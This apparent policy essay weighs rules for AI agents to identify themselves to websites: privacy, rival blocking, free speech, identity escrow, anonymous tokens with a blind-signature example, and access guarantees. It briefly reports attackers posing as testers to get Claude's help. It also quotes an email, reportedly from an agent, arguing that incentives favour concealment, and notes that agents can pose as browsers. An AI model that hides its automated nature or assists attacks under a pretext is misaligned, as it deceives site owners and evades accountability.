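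EFF favours technical measures against overaggressive crawling. These work well against a crawler that uses a few addresses, but a site can't limit one client's requests when they come from thousands of addresses, as they do with xAI's software. San Saba News' *Stop the Bad Bots*, an opinion piece supporting the bill, complains that scrapers also route traffic through hijacked devices in ordinary homes. Publishers therefore have a good case for being able to count a client's requests, though it doesn't follow that they need the client's name.

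### A name that follows a user from site to site

A label that names only the operator reveals little about the users of a large service. If a million people use the same hosted agent, a pharmacy that checks its signature learns only that one of them visited. But someone who runs an agent for personal use and signs with their own domain would identify themselves to every site it visits, so the same rule would reduce their privacy much more than an OpenAI customer's.

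The risk is greater if the label contains something specific to each user. Suppose an agent sends the same user number to an airline, a pharmacy and a debt adviser. The number has no name attached until the user books a flight and enters their passport details. If the three companies then share records, or use the same company to filter their traffic, they can connect all three visits to that passport. A number required by law would also be harder to get rid of than a browser cookie, which users can delete.

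A statement of purpose can also reveal too much. Bandara and colleagues want agents to send their intent in a standard header. If an agent used that header to disclose that its user was flying to a funeral on Thursday, the airline would learn that the user can't wait for a cheaper flight.

Defenders mostly need to reach the operator, who can use a time and an address to work out which user's session caused a problem. Each site that needs to recognise returning customers could receive its own pseudonym for each customer, as with Cloudflare's Hashed User ID. Either way, the operator would have a list of everything its users' agents visited, which thieves could steal and courts could demand. EFF (2018) raised a related objection when it opposed California's bot law, arguing that the state might struggle to enforce labels without unmasking the people behind the bots.

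Deleting the records after 30 days would help protect users, but it would leave the operator with nothing to check if a complaint arrived three months later. Anthropic took about that long to discover one of the breaches in its tests.

### Rivals that a site can refuse by name

A shop that recognises a competitor's agent can refuse it for reasons unrelated to security. Amazon wanted a label on Comet so that it could block Comet's shopping assistant. EFF expects publishers to use disclosure to shut out researchers, dissidents and anyone who hasn't paid for a licence. Brown points out that retailers also use bots to collect competitors' public prices. A retailer that recognised one of these bots could block it or show it the wrong price.

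If one in five hotel websites blocks agents that identify themselves, such an agent would miss about ten hotels when comparing 50. A rival agent that presents itself as Chrome would see most of those ten. Its users would notice the better prices, but few would check the request headers to see how the agent identified itself.

In *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*, the security expert Schneier published an email from a sender who claimed to be a Claude agent trying to earn money online. The sender complained that it declared itself an AI in the first line of every post and got the same refusals as a scraper that doesn't identify itself. It said that CAPTCHAs, address reputation and rules about account age had stopped it, while identity checks had not blocked it once in 20 hours. It concluded that "every incentive in that design points toward concealment". Schneier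 accepted in the comments that a person might have written the email. That makes it weak evidence of what agents experience, but the argument about incentives doesn't depend on who wrote it.

Sites also have legitimate reasons to refuse agents, since they pay for the traffic and may earn nothing from it. A legal duty to identify agents could make competition between developers fairer if regulators caught most of the developers who ignored it. If regulators caught few, customers would move to the least honest developers.

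The same concern applies to technical standards. EFF argues that the IETF should not turn neutral protocols into restrictive requirements designed to monetise Internet access.

### Free speech and compelled disclosure

The First Amendment to the U.S. Constitution limits the government's power to make people say things and protects anonymous speech. EFF relied on both principles in 2018. The law-review article *Regulating Bot Speech* accepts that a bare disclosure seems harmless at first, since it neither censors anyone nor names the person behind an account. But it argues that enforcement can unmask that person and that the rules can help private companies and other governments to censor. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Cavalier Bot Regulation and the First Amendment's Threat Model* warns that imprecise laws may suppress the voices they are meant to protect.

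These arguments mainly concern bots that talk to people. A SYN packet or a request for a web page expresses very little, so the objection to compelled speech is probably weaker for traffic labels. Courts also tend to be more lenient about laws that make businesses disclose plain facts. Loss of anonymity is a more serious concern, especially if a label would expose a reporter or someone reading about a sensitive subject. A law that required only the word "automated" would be easier to defend than one that required a name and every possible use of the content.

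### Exempting some purposes

A legislature could exempt some activities from labelling, such as authorized testing, journalism, academic research and archiving. An exempt operator would send unlabelled traffic as it does now, keep evidence of its purpose, and show it only if a regulator or court asked.

If journalists and researchers were exempt, somebody would have to decide who qualifies, often from documents the operator wrote. A company that resells articles could set up a "research institute" to qualify. The GTG-1002 attackers posed as defensive testers to get Claude's help. An official could also abuse the exemption by denying it to a critical newspaper.

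Exemptions based on conduct would leave less room for such disputes. A law could exempt tests that the owner has approved, and visits to public pages below a daily limit if the operator doesn't republish the content. That would cover most pricing audits and exclude bulk scraping. The operator would have to keep logs, because a site can't add up visits from many addresses by itself. An exemption would protect the reporter only from the penalty, so the site could still block any agent it detected.

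### Leaving the name with a third party

An operator could also leave its name with an escrow service, which would release the name only on a legal order:

1. The operator proves its identity to the service.
2. The service gives the operator a signed number and a forwarding email address.
3. The agent shows the number to a site, which checks the signature. The site learns that the service knows who the operator is, but not the name.
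4. If something goes wrong, the site's owner writes to the forwarding address.
5. If that fails and the agent has caused damage, the owner takes the evidence to a judge. The judge hears the operator's objections before deciding whether to order the service to release the name.

This would be harder to abuse than New York's subpoena, because the owner would have to show a judge evidence of actual damage. Limiting how the owner may use the name would also help.

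Site owners would have to trust the service to check identities properly, and operators would have to trust it to keep those identities secret. A service used by undercover reporters and security researchers would hold a list that criminals and governments would want. Using several services would limit the damage from one leak, but dishonest operators would choose the one with the weakest checks. A company could also exaggerate the harm done by an agent's probe to get the service to reveal which reporter was investigating it.

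Escrow suits scans and uninvited tests best. A scanner could put its number in the reverse DNS name of its address, which would give a defender someone to write to without the scanner having to change its packets. Escrow wouldn't help a pricing audit, because the shop could tell from the number that the visitor is automated. The number would also have to change often, or sites could use it to track the operator.

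### Proving good standing without a name

With an anonymous credential, an agent can prove that an issuer has approved its operator without revealing which operator it is. Rescorla and Barnes's proposal and the Private Access Control Tokens that Cloudflare is developing both pursue this aim. The designs differ, but a blind signature, which the cryptographer David Chaum devised in the early 1980s, shows how such a proof is possible. Here is a version with very small numbers, in which "mod 33" means the remainder after dividing by 33:

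```
Issuer publishes:     33 and the exponent 3   (its secret exponent is 7)
Agent picks:          token 5, random blinding number 2
Agent sends issuer:   5 × 2³ mod 33 = 7
Issuer returns:       7⁷ mod 33 = 28
Agent unblinds:       28 ÷ 2 = 14
Agent shows site:     token 5, signature 14
Site checks:          14³ mod 33 = 5, which matches the token
```

Before signing, the issuer checks that the operator has a working contact address and no unresolved complaints. The issuer sees only the numbers 7 and 28, while the site sees only 5 and 14. Because the blinding number is random and secret, the issuer and the site can't connect the two pairs even if they compare records. A real system uses numbers hundreds of digits long. The site records each token so nobody can use it twice.

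Access tokens could give publishers much of what they need to control traffic. If an issuer gave each operator 1,000 tokens a day and a site required one per page, an operator couldn't get more pages by spreading its requests over thousands of IP addresses. Sites would have to refuse clients without tokens for this to work, so ordinary visitors would also need tokens or another way in.

Sites have to trust the issuer's checks, and the issuer could abuse its power to refuse operators. Operators also need to confirm that the issuer uses the same key for everyone, because a separate key for one operator would make its tokens recognizable. If only three operators use the system, a site may be able to guess from the timing of a visit which one is visiting.

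An operator approved for anonymous credentials could sell its tokens to a spammer, and a site that received them couldn't identify the seller to the issuer. Issuing tokens in small daily batches would limit the damage. The larger drawback is that defenders wouldn't know whom to contact. The companies that Claude attacked during Anthropic's tests would have learned only that an approved operator was responsible. Anonymous credentials therefore suit browsing much better than security testing.

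### Guaranteeing access to agents that identify themselves

An access guarantee like the one *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* proposes would compensate operators for the risk of being recognised. Once an agent had shown that a user authorised it, the site would have to treat the agent like that user unless the site could point to a concrete harm. A regulator could settle disputes about what counts as harm.

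Sites would have to trust the proof that a real user was involved. A scraper could abuse that proof by recruiting thousands of account holders and copying a few pages through each. Limiting each account to the number of pages a person might plausibly open would reduce this abuse, though sites and developers would disagree about what that number should be.

Sites could also cheat by admitting a rival's agent and then giving it slower pages, higher prices or a false sold-out notice. The agent's developer might never find out. To catch this, a regulator would have to send unlabelled agents to the same shop and compare the results, much as The Markup did with its crawlers. A law that guaranteed labelled agents access would therefore also need to exempt covert audits.
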